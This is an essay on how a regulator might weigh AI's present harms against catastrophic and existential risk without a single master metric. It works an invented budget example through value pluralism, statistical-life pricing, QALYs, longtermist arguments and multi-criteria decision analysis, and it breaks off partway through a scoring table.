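# Governing AI's present harms and long-run risks without a single measure of value

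## The choice regulators face and what a master metric would be

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does harm in ordinary ways, and it may also do harm on a scale with few precedents. *Present harms* are those that AI systems already cause, many of which will continue. For example, a hiring program rejects a qualified applicant, a benefits system cuts off a family entitled to support, or a fraudster clones a relative's voice. A *catastrophic risk* is the chance of an event that causes mass deaths or comparable damage. The risk is *existential* if the event would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

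A regulator with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on AI's present harms and how much on its long-run risks. One proposal is to score every effect of each policy on a single scale, called a *master metric*, and choose the policy with the highest total. An analyst lists the effects, converts them into the same unit, multiplies the uncertain ones by their probability, and adds them up. The unit might be money, years of life, or expected future welfare (roughly, how well people's lives will go, summed over everyone and weighted by probability). Economists and philosophers disagree about whether public decisions need such a scale and whether a sound one exists.

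In an invented example, an agency has $1 billion to spend over ten years and can choose one of four packages, each of which costs the full amount. A wrongful refusal occurs when an AI system wrongly denies someone a job, a benefit or medical care. Estimates of p, the probability of an AI-caused event that kills 10 million people, range from 0.01% to 1%.

| Package | Wrongful refusals prevented | Deaths from present harms prevented | Cut in p | Expected deaths prevented in all, if p is 0.01% | Expected deaths prevented in all, if p is 1% |
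|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRESENT | 200,000 | 300 | none | 300 | 300 |
| CATASTROPHE | none | none | 10% of p | 100 | 10,000 |
| MIXED | 130,000 | 200 | 7% of p | 270 | 7,200 |
| PLEDGE | 100,000 | 150 | 5% of p | 200 | 5,150 |

The last two columns are calculated from expected deaths. If p is 1%, the event causes 100,000 expected deaths (1% of 10 million), and CATASTROPHE, which lowers p to 0.9%, saves a tenth of that, or 10,000 lives. If p is 0.01%, the same package saves 100. These are averages over possible outcomes, so they don't correspond to identifiable people. Even on the high estimate, CATASTROPHE has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing the event, and otherwise the billion dollars has no visible effect.

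If only deaths count, the best package depends on p. PRESENT is best when p is below about 0.014%, MIXED is best between there and about 0.067%, and CATASTROPHE is best above that. The range of estimates for p overlaps all three intervals. To count wrongful refusals as well, someone has to decide how many of them are as bad as one death. At a p of 1%, PRESENT ties with CATASTROPHE only if about 21 wrongful refusals are as bad as one death. At a p of 0.1%, the number is about 286. Every master metric includes an exchange rate of this kind, even if no one writes it down.

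Comparing MIXED with PLEDGE requires no such number, because MIXED does better on refusals, on deaths and on p. PLEDGE is therefore a *dominated option*, meaning that another option is at least as good on every value and better on at least one.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Arguments over choices like this one are usually described as "near-term" versus "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) reviewed existing definitions and found that the two words combine four differences. The first two are capabilities, or whether the concern is today's systems or much more advanced ones, and impacts, or whether the effects on society come soon or far in the future. The other two are certainty, or whether researchers understand the problem well or are speculating, and extremity, or whether they care about effects of every size or chiefly about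 very large ones. All four are matters of degree. One author they cite defined "near-term" by when an issue arises but "long-term" by how advanced the AI is.

The four often occur together, which is presumably why two words seemed enough, but they don't have to. For example, scoring systems like those in use now could entrench inequality irreversibly, in which case current capabilities would have very long-run effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers had neglected this combination. Grouping the four together also makes people misread each other. Their example is the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who in 2016 answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI with survey data showing that experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed they would.

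PRESENT and CATASTROPHE differ in certainty and extremity. The figures don't show how they compare on the other two dimensions, since the event that kills 10 million might come from next year's systems or from systems decades away. Caring little about the distant future is therefore not yet a reason to care little about p.

Prunkl and Whittlestone see two kinds of disagreement behind the labels, and only one is about value. Some disagreements are empirical, such as how fast AI will advance, how severe the various harms will be, and whether anyone can do useful work on a problem so far ahead. The AI researcher Andrew Ng expressed a doubt of this kind when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Others are normative, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim than people not yet born, or whether the worst off come first. Two officials might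 both vote for PRESENT, one because she puts p at 0.01%, the other because he accepts 1% but thinks the state owes most to its worst-off citizens. Better evidence about p could change her vote but would not change his. A master metric would have to settle disagreements about value like his as well as empirical ones like hers.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, object to dividing the field. They count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, whether it concerns bias and privacy or terrorism and autonomous systems, and they think people should judge each effort on its merits. This removes an arbitrary line, but the agency still doesn't know how to compare 200,000 fewer refusals with a slightly smaller p.

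### Three separate claims about value

The quarrel over a master metric would be easier to follow if three claims did not so often pass for one another:

- There is only one ultimate value, for instance welfare. This is *value monism*. *Value pluralism* is the view that there are several ultimate values, none reducible to another.
- All values share a unit of measurement. Two values that lack a common unit are *incommensurable*.
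- Of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Two options are *incomparable* if neither is better and they are not equally good.

The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes these ideas in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013). One value reduces to another when it consists entirely in that other value. If a painting's beauty is just the pleasure it gives viewers, for example, beauty reduces to pleasure. A shared unit means a cardinal scale, like a thermometer's, which gives the size of a difference as well as its direction. A comparison is always made in some respect. PRESENT is plainly better than CATASTROPHE with respect to refusals prevented, but the difficulty is in judging which is better overall. Not all philosophers use Chang's vocabulary. *Incommensurable Values*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh, uses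 "incommensurable" for options when neither is better and they are not equally good, so the word can express a much stronger claim in one author's work than in another's.

Someone can hold one of these claims without the others. A pluralist, for example, might think that neither justice nor the preservation of life is a form of the other, but that lives come first. She therefore orders the packages by expected deaths prevented and looks at refusals only to break a tie. At a p of 0.1% her order is CATASTROPHE (1,000 deaths), MIXED (900), PLEDGE (650), PRESENT (300). She can rank every pair without saying how many refusals equal a death. Pluralists with less rigid priorities can rank too. Chang points out that people order things by importance without any unit for the gaps between them, and that they sometimes have a rough unit where they lack a precise one.

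A monist may believe that only welfare ultimately matters and still have no unit for measuring it, if he thinks welfare comes in different kinds. Chang borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which the sharp rush of pleasure at good news and the long, slow pleasure of an afternoon on the beach are both pleasures but differ in more than amount. Similarly, the humiliation of a wrongful refusal and the loss of forty years of life might both be losses of welfare yet have no common scale. Andersson and Hsieh allow that a monist might go further and find some options incomparable. Their example is John Stuart Mill, who thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, though they add that one may doubt whether Mill was a monist. That doubt is fair, because the more kinds of welfare a monist accepts, the harder it is to distinguish him from a pluralist.

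A pluralist about value can also use a single unit. The philosopher James Griffin argued that people can have a "super-scale" without a "super-value", because they can rank different goods by their worth to a life even if the goods share no single ingredient. His critics suspect that worth to a life is itself a super-value. A unit may also be only a convention. Aristotle denied that money measures all value, but Chang reads him as hinting that a currency might measure goods well enough for practical purposes. A legislature could likewise set the price of a wrongful refusal at, say, $50,000 without a theory of what justice is.

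Of the three claims, a master metric needs the one about a common unit, or a convention that stands in for such a unit. A complete ranking then follows, because any two totals are either equal or one is higher. An analyst who does not know p cannot work out the totals, but that is a separate difficulty. A complete ranking does not imply a common unit, so defenders of a master metric cannot establish a unit by observing that people rank such things every day. Critics who show that justice and life have no common unit still have to show that the agency cannot rank its packages.

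Someone who rejects all three claims can still, it seems, rank MIXED above PLEDGE, since MIXED is better on every count. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) reports Chang's argument that adding more of one good to a life can fail to improve the whole, because it upsets the balance among the goods. Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz reply that balance is then itself a value and belongs on the list. Their reply seems right for policy. An official who prefers PLEDGE should tell her colleagues which value is missing from the list.

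### Two pluralists and the utilitarian reply

Isaiah Berlin is the best-known pluralist in political thought. The Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library describes *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, as the most discussed and most contested of his texts. In it, Berlin rejects the old belief that all good things must in the end fit together. He argues that ordinary experience doesn't support it, because people face choices between equally ultimate ends and must sacrifice some to realise others. He calls the belief that one formula could harmonise them all "demonstrably false". He also thinks it dangerous, because a ruler who is sure of the final harmony can justify any sacrifice on the way there, and he lists "the happiness of future generations" among the ideals to which people have sacrificed individuals. His argument establishes that values conflict, which is a weaker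 claim than that they can't be compared. Two programmes that both save lives can be compared by the number saved, yet they conflict if the agency can pay for only one. Berlin himself writes of weighing liberty against equality, justice, happiness and security.

Many people assume that nobody can rationally weigh two considerations unless some common consideration lies behind both. The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams called this assumption, which underlies the demand for one scale, "at once very powerful and utterly baseless", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pluralism. He pointed out that people weigh aesthetic considerations against economic ones without treating beauty as a kind of saving. Williams and Stocker also drew attention to regret. If the agency rightly picks CATASTROPHE, it still has something to regret on behalf of the people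 whom AI systems go on refusing, and a lower p does not compensate them. This regret would be odd if all value were of one kind, since the agency would have chosen more of the same thing. Williams's examples show that people weigh unlike things, but they reveal little about how people do so or what makes one weighing better than another. A regulator who has to defend a decision in public will want to know both.

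Utilitarians hold that the right act or policy is the one that produces the most welfare, and many of them are monists. The philosopher Thomas Hurka explains how a monist can account for regret. If the choice is between five units of pleasure for one person and ten for another, choosing the ten is right, but one can still be sorry that the first person gets nothing. Pluralists object that this is no *moral* loss, since on the monist's own view only the total counts morally, and the dispute remains unresolved. For policy, the more important utilitarian point is that what makes an act right is a separate question from how people should decide what to do. Even if only welfare matters, officials who aim at it directly may produce less of it than officials who treat fairness and safety as if each counted for its own sake. So a monist can oppose a master metric as a working tool, just as a pluralist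 can accept one as a convention. This helps the metric's defenders, since they need not rely on monism, which Chang reports most philosophers find implausible. The philosopher Blum names only five contemporary authors who defend it.

These disputes have produced four positions on the agency's choice. Defenders of a single metric would put a value on refusals, settle on a p and choose the package with the highest total. Some of them are longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter greatly and, in the strong form of the view, that these effects usually determine which option is best. A second group keeps several values and weighs them, either by judgement or with openly stated weights. A third holds that certain rights and limits on risk must not be traded away for any benefit. A fourth relies on procedure, reasoning that people who still disagree about value may be able to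 agree on a package or bargain over one. The four camps disagree about whether it is irrational to act without a complete ranking, and some philosophers add a fourth relation, parity, to better, worse and equal. The camps also disagree about what to do when p is tiny or unknown, whether work on present harms detracts from work on catastrophes, and how well common metrics have served the public bodies that use them.

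## The case for one metric

An agency that declines to weigh wrongful refusals against deaths still does so implicitly when it chooses between CATASTROPHE and MIXED. Suppose p is 0.1%. CATASTROPHE then prevents 1,000 expected deaths, while MIXED prevents 900 expected deaths and 130,000 wrongful refusals. If the agency chooses MIXED, it gives up 100 expected lives, so it treats 1,300 refusals as at least as bad as one death. If it chooses CATASTROPHE, it treats 1,300 refusals as no worse than one death. Defenders of a single metric conclude that the agency should state in advance how many refusals it counts as equal to one death, so that people can see the figure and object to it.

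They also want different offices to use the same rate. Suppose a health regulator and a benefits regulator each have $10 million left to spend. The health regulator can prevent either one death or 1,000 refusals, and picks the refusals. The benefits regulator can prevent either one death or 5,000 refusals, and picks the death. Both choices look reasonable, and together they prevent one death and 1,000 refusals. But if both offices had chosen the other way, they would have prevented one death and 5,000 refusals for the same money. Any common rate, whether 500 refusals to a death or 10,000, would have avoided this waste.

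This is probably the best argument for a metric, because it doesn't depend on monism. The wasteful pair of choices is a dominated option, and choosing it is a mistake on anybody's values. But the argument only supports using a consistent rate, not any particular one. It also assumes that refusals do similar amounts of harm. If losing a benefit does less harm than losing medical treatment, the two offices may have had good reason to use different rates, and the analyst needs a separate rate for each kind of refusal.

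### Money

US regulators usually express costs and benefits in money. They price deaths using the *value of a statistical life*, which comes from what people will pay for slightly lower risks. If 10,000 workers would each give up $1,000 in wages to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying at work, together they would give up $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is a price for small risks spread over many people, not a sum for which anyone would agree to die. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, reports that American agencies infer the price mainly from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

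The agency in the example can price its packages in the same way. At $10 million a death and, say, $10,000 a refusal, 1,000 refusals count as much as one death. The benefits of each package, in billions of dollars, are then:

| Package | If p is 0.01% | If p is 0.1% | If p is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRESENT | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| CATASTROPHE | 1.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| MIXED | 4.0 | 10.3 | 73.3 |
| PLEDGE | 3.0 | 7.5 | 52.5 |

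PRESENT has the highest total when p is below about 0.024%, MIXED when p is between that and 0.11%, and CATASTROPHE when p is higher. An official who thinks $10,000 is insultingly low for a wrongful denial of medical care can use $50,000 instead, which moves the two boundaries up to about 0.064% and 0.28%. This fivefold increase moves the boundaries by a factor of less than three, while the estimates of p differ by a factor of 100, so the agency would do better to spend its time on p. Without the arithmetic, the disagreements over the dollar value and over p might have seemed equally important.

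The value of a statistical life can also suggest how large the budget should be in the first place. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, used it to work out what a society should pay to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a typical person with income y, who spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. If the person survives the dangerous period, the rest of life is worth V, which Jones multiplies by a discount factor β because it lies in the future. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

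u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u is the satisfaction that comes from consumption. At the best x, the last dollar does the same amount of good in either use. Consuming it adds u′(c), the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. Spending it on safety lowers the probability of extinction by −δ′(x), and so adds that fraction of βV:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

To express this in shares of income, multiply both sides by x and divide both by u′(c) × c. The left side becomes x/c, which is the same as s/(1 − s) if s is the share of income that goes to safety. On the right, let η stand for −δ′(x) × x/δ(x), the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's condition is then:

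s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c) × c)

Spending on safety, relative to consumption, should equal the effectiveness of the spending, times the risk, times the value of remaining life in years of consumption. Jones uses numbers he considers low. He sets the risk at 1% and effectiveness at 0.01, which means that 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its current size. American consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or roughly 1.8% of GDP. The effectiveness figure has the least evidence behind it of the three, since Jones offers it as plausible and does not derive it from any safety programme.

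In Jones's full model, spending can become less effective as the easy gains run out. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, it arrives after ten years, and even unlimited money could remove only half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower it from 1% to 0.75%. These are poor returns, yet the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the whole decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, or if the risk stays at 1% but a life is worth only $5 million. None of these figures includes any value for future generations. When Jones counts one future generation the size of the present population, at twice the value per person, the baseline share rises to 29.5%.

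Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values, including a risk anywhere between zero and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. The abstract of the published chapter keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. For America, 1% is more than $310 billion a year. In January 2026 Jones said he couldn't name an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026).

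The runs in which the best amount to spend was zero deserve more attention than the average, and Jones gives a rule of thumb for them. It multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (a half in the baseline), the years of spending (ten), and what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk (60% of a year's GDP). If the product is below 1, the best amount to spend is nothing. The product is 3 in the baseline, where the risk is 1%, but it would be 0.3 if the risk were 0.1%. A tenfold disagreement about the risk, which is modest for this field, is therefore enough to change the best amount to spend from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

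Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk. But she doubts that his benchmarks show what people are willing to pay to avoid extinction. Jones uses the value of a statistical life and the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Neither car accidents nor Covid-19 threatened everyone, and the people who paid for car safety or pandemic measures got much of the protection themselves.

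Asteroid defence is closer to the case of AI, since a government already spends money to prevent a disaster that could kill everyone. Chevalier puts the chance that an asteroid destroys the United States, or a large part of it, at 2.4 in a million per year. She guesses that NASA's programme, which changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022, has halved that chance. Over ten years, that is a reduction of 12 in a million, or about 4,100 expected lives saved in a population of 340 million. On a generous count the programme cost $3 billion, so the country paid about $0.75 million per expected American life saved. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million, because he reduces $10 million to account for the ten years of life that people will already have lived.

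Her estimate is rough, and it assumes that every dollar bought the same amount of safety. She notes that other assumptions would raise the figure, though probably not to the usual level. Lack of public support doesn't explain the gap, since in a 2023 survey 60% of American adults put asteroid defence at the top of NASA's priorities. Chevalier suggests that people may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may find very small probabilities hard to judge. Countries may also leave the work to others, because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Only the United States and Europe spend a meaningful amount.

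This is awkward for Jones, because the value of a statistical life gets its authority from what people actually pay. If $0.75 million replaces $7.5 million in his baseline, the product in his rule of thumb falls to 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero. Similarly, if the agency priced deaths in a catastrophe at $0.75 million and all other deaths at $10 million, it would not choose CATASTROPHE even at a p of 1%. A defender of the metric can answer that free-riding and confusion about small numbers explain a low budget without justifying it, and that a tenfold gap between two prices for the same life is the sort of mistake a metric should reveal. That seems a good answer, but it doesn't address the possibility, which studies of dangerous jobs cannot test, that people see extinction as something other than a very large number of separate deaths.

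Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion from a list of actual programmes. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that the next century carries a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. They assume that such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion. That gives an American about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

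Shulman and Thornley's proposals include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy, and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount the benefits at 7% a year for ten years, as if all the costs came at the start and all the benefits at the end, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that would go to Americans already alive. On assumptions they find more reasonable (a 0.5-point cut in risk, $11.8 million a life, and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

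The argument depends on the programme cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To defend this figure, Shulman and Thornley imagine a great many worlds that fit our present evidence and claim that their programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but at their cautious prices the programme needs a reduction of about 0.06 points just to break even, so the margin is not large. Jones is far more pessimistic about what money can buy. In his baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by a quarter of a point, an average of about $12 trillion for each tenth of a point. That is some 30 times what Shulman and Thornley expect to pay, although their figure covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. Most of their money goes to pandemics, and AI safety and governance might take up to $10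 billion. Because both papers give their numbers, a reader can easily see how much they disagree about what the spending would achieve, even though they use nearly the same price for a life and agree that governments should spend more.

A money metric based on what each person would pay for safety would also count poorer people's deaths for less, because they pay less to avoid the same risk. Chevalier notes that estimates of the value of a statistical life are about half as large in Europe as in the United States, roughly in line with incomes. An agency can count all deaths equally by using one average figure, but that figure is then a convention and no longer measures what the people at risk would pay.

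### Years of life

Counting years of life avoids the problem of income. A *quality-adjusted life-year* (QALY) is one year in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. A treatment that gives a patient ten more years at half of full health gains five QALYs. Measured in QALYs, a death at 30 is usually a greater loss than a death at 80 because the younger person loses more years, whereas the value of a statistical life is the same for both.

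This could change the agency's choice. Suppose that present harms mostly kill ill and elderly people with ten good years left, while the catastrophe would kill people of all ages, with 40 good years left on average. At a p of 0.01%, PRESENT prevents the most deaths but saves only 3,000 years of life, compared with 4,000 for CATASTROPHE and 4,800 for MIXED. QALYs measure only health and length of life, so an agency that used them alone would give no weight to most wrongful refusals. For example, a job applicant whom a program wrongly rejects loses no QALYs unless the rejection makes her ill.

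To compare QALYs with other spending, analysts still need to put a price on them. Shulman and Thornley think there is little justification for either the $50,000 that American researchers often cite or the £20,000 to £30,000 that Britain's health advisory body recommends. They prefer at least $100,000, roughly the American figure adjusted for inflation and growth. At that price, their cautious estimate of the programme's benefits is $412 billion, barely above its $400 billion cost. At $50,000, the benefits would be halved and the programme as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test, although they believe many of its parts would still pass.

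Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses years of life to decide when, if ever, to launch AI that is far more capable than any human. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. Superintelligence might bring that improvement. In his simplest model people have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch succeeds, their yearly risk of death stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if:

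(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. The limit is that high mainly because of the assumed 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people only 20 more years, or 60 in all, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom calls his assumption conservative, since superintelligence might prevent accidents and infections as well as ageing, but nobody has evidence about how long people would live in such a world.

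Jones found something similar in earlier work on whether to develop AI at all. If AI raised economic growth to 10% a year, people who valued the extra consumption highly would accept a 33% chance of extinction, while more risk-averse people would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even the more risk-averse people would accept about 25%. Someone who cares only about her own survival has no reason to mind whether she dies of cancer or of AI, so she looks at her total risk of dying.

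Developers could also wait while research makes the system safer, so a choice between launching now and never launching is unrealistic. But people would die in the meantime. Bostrom represents the 40 remaining years as a constant 2.5% chance of dying in each year before the launch, which is higher than the world's actual death rate. His next model weighs these deaths against the gains in safety, and the best time to launch depends on how fast safety improves. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, his formula implies that it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That takes just over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and if it starts below 19%, it is best to launch now. Very slow progress also tends to favour an early launch, since there is little to gain by waiting.

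Bostrom then discounts future years by 3% annually, which lengthens the best wait because centuries of extra life count for less. Assuming that life after the launch would be twice as good shortens the wait. People may also value an extra year less when they already have many. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years if they won and killed them if they lost, even if they were also offered $10,000, yet a metric that only adds up years makes this a good bet. When Bostrom allows for diminishing value, the best waits become longer, but not dramatically.

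His more elaborate models divide the wait into the time before developers have a system they could launch and the time between then and full deployment. He thinks researchers will learn fastest at the start of the second period, because they can then test the actual system. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Testing is also a reason to keep the launch date flexible, since developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. The best date also differs from person to person. The old, the ill and the poor have less to lose from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off brings the date forward.

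Bostrom counts only people who already exist and leaves out considerations such as the moral status of digital minds. He also models the date as something one decision-maker can set, although nobody can. An attempted pause might push development into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He therefore writes that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

### All future lives

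Bostrom had earlier reached nearly the opposite view of delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. As he now summarises it, even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. If humanity has a billion good years ahead of it, each percentage point of existential risk means losing 10 million of those years on average, so removing one point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years.

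Longtermists use the same reasoning to argue for spending on existential risk. Shulman and Thornley set out the best-known version, drawing on *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill and on MacAskill's later work. It assumes that the expected number of future people is enormous, that their lives will be good on average, and that, other things being equal, it is better if more good lives exist. It concludes that extinction would be an overwhelming loss, far larger than the deaths of everyone alive. Many people reject the third premise. They think it is good to make people happy but see no loss if additional people never exist.

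Accepting the argument would settle the agency's choice. Suppose that one in 100 of the events in the example would end humanity and so prevent a trillion (10^12) future lives. Each event then prevents 10 billion future lives on average, in addition to killing 10 million people. Even at a p of 0.01%, CATASTROPHE saves 100,000 expected future lives, and PRESENT would match it only if a wrongful refusal were about half as bad as a death. CATASTROPHE comes out ahead at every p in the range, so disagreements about p or about how bad a refusal is no longer matter. The result now depends on the one in 100 and the trillion, for which the agency has no evidence. MIXED could tie with CATASTROPHE only if the agency supposed that as few as one event in 10,000 would end humanity, and then only at the lowest p. Whether such small and speculative probabilities should decide a sum is a separate dispute.

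*Beyond Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the view that people who count future lives should target only existential risk, and the arithmetic gives the challenge some support. If humanity is very likely to survive, making its whole future 1% better is worth about as much as raising its chance of survival by one percentage point. This could matter for PRESENT. If AI systems that wrongly refuse people permanently entrenched inequality, preventing refusals now would also have very long-run benefits, which the calculation above leaves out. A longtermist might therefore support work on present harms if she had some reason to think their effects would last.

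Shulman and Thornley address their argument to longtermists, but they think the appeal to future lives would justify more than a democracy could accept. If losing future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice by people now alive is justified if it slightly lowers existential risk. A government that accepted this might pay researchers to stay away from technologies with only very small risks, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation. It would fund these projects by raising taxes and cutting spending on pensions, medical care and parks. Most citizens would not tolerate this, so no democratic government could sustain the policy.

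Shulman and Thornley therefore advise longtermists to campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, arguing that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much. The cheapest and most effective measures, such as AI safety research and better biosecurity, already pass a cost-benefit test because of the lives they would save now. Further measures would achieve less because they overlap with the earlier ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes 0.5 percentage points, but halving the other afterwards removes only 0.25. The example shows that returns diminish, but not how quickly they do so across a real budget, and Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much risk their approach would leave in place.

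A cost-benefit test still leaves out some things that longtermists want, above all refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would let citizens decide how much to spend on these. If Americans were each willing to give $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but they should not press governments to spend more than citizens are willing to give. The proposal uses money to measure what citizens care about, whichever theory of value is true.

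The unit and the choice of whose lives to count can reverse the advice on whether to delay superintelligence, even when everyone agrees about the facts. Suppose that launching it now would carry a 10% risk of extinction, and that safety work would remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If only people now alive count, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to launch immediately. If all future people count, and the future would otherwise last a billion years, the best wait is about 150 years, even if the years of waiting are worth nothing. Almost everyone alive today would be dead by then. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity, the best wait would fall to about 22 years.

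Critics may take this as evidence that a master metric only moves the disagreement to an earlier stage, where fewer people will notice it. Monists can reply that both calculations use the same scale and differ over whether people who may never exist have a claim on us. Pluralists must answer that question too, since they can't weigh future people's interests without deciding whether those people count. A monist can add that one of the two answers is correct, and that two analysts who know exactly where they disagree are better placed than two officials who merely feel differently about delay.

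Still, an agency can't use either metric to show that it is the right one. Bostrom himself describes the two perspectives as lenses that each show some of the considerations, and he thinks a full evaluation may be out of reach. An agency that wanted a master metric would have to pick one of the two.

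## Many values weighed by judgement or by explicit weights

An agency can also compare its packages without a master metric. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, described how people do this with moral duties. The chapter comes from the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) ranks among the most important works of twentieth-century moral philosophy.

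Ross thought that people have several basic duties, none of which is a form of another. They should keep promises, make up for wrongs they have done, repay services, see that happiness goes to those who merit it, help others, improve themselves and avoid injuring anyone. He called these *prima facie duties*, meaning that each one makes an act right unless a stronger duty counts against it. There is no formula for resolving conflicts between them, so a person has to study the situation until she forms a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty is stronger. Ross was as sure of the duties as of the axioms of arithmetic, but he thought nobody could be certain about a particular case. He compared such judgements to judging a poem's beauty, which no one can deduce from a list of its merits and faults.

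Ross's main argument against simply adding up benefits concerns promises. If keeping a promise to A would do A 1,000 units of good and breaking it would do B 1,001, someone who counts only benefits has to break it. Ross thought few people would accept this. Utilitarians reply that the sum is incomplete, because a broken promise also weakens the trust everyone relies on. Ross answered that B's gain can always be made large enough to outweigh the loss of trust too, and the utilitarian must then break the promise. He also imagined two men dying alone together. If one breaks a promise to the other, he can't damage anyone's trust in promises, yet breaking it still seems wrong.

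Ross still thought that a much larger benefit to B would justify breaking the promise, and that people under no special obligation should do the most good they can. On his view, if the government's own software had wrongly cut families off from benefits, the agency would owe them reparation as well as help. Its officials could then reasonably choose PRESENT even if CATASTROPHE did slightly more good. But another official could study the same facts and form the opposite opinion, and Ross offers the two of them no way to find out where they differ. He wasn't writing for regulators, who have to explain their decisions to people who disagree.

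### Scores and weights

*Multi-criteria decision analysis* (MCDA) makes the weighing explicit. Analysts score each option on several criteria, give each criterion a weight, and add up the weighted scores. The British government explains a simple version to its officials in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, which it updated in 2024.

Officials begin by choosing the criteria, in consultation with experts and interested groups. The criteria should cover every difference between the options that matters, and performance on one criterion should not affect performance on another. For the agency, the three obvious criteria are refusals prevented, deaths from present harms prevented, and the cut in p. The first two may overlap, since a wrongful refusal of medical care can kill the patient, so the agency would have to count each such case only once.

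Next, the best option on each criterion gets 100 points and the worst gets 0. In the simple version, the others get points in proportion to what they achieve:

| Package | Refusals | Deaths from present harms | Cut in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRESENT | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| CATASTROPHE | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| MIXED | 65 | 67 | 70 |
| PLEDGE | 50 | 50 | 50 |

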